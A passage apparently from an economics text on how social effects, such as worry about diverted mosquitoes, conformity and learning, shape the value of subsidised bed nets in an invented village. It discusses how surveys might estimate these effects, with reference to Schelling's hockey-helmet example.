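In the invented village, where *b* is 2, the first three rows of the table have g = 2 and r = 2; g = 1 and r = 0; and g = 0 and r = −2. Suppose a survey found that hardly anyone worried about diverted mosquitoes or relied on other people's nets, so that r was between −0.5 and 0. The average gain would then be between 8 and 15 shillings, instead of between −12 and 42.

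Estimating r from such a survey would be difficult. People can say whether they worry about mosquitoes from next door, but they can't easily say how much, and few will admit to buying something because everyone else did. An answer such as "my neighbours told me it was good" could also reflect either conformity or learning. It isn't obvious that learning makes going without a net feel worse by the same amount as it makes having one feel better. Measuring malaria among families without nets, in villages where a lottery had varied the number of nets, would give the true health effect but not the one people perceive.

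Asking households about other people's choices may be more useful than asking about their own. Families that pay full price could say whether they would vote for a subsidy for poorer families only, or how much they would pay to have it or prevent it. Their answers would reflect b₀*p*, the part of the payoff that their own purchases can't reveal. Schelling's hockey players, who played without helmets but would not have minded a rule requiring everyone to wear one, gave the same kind of information.
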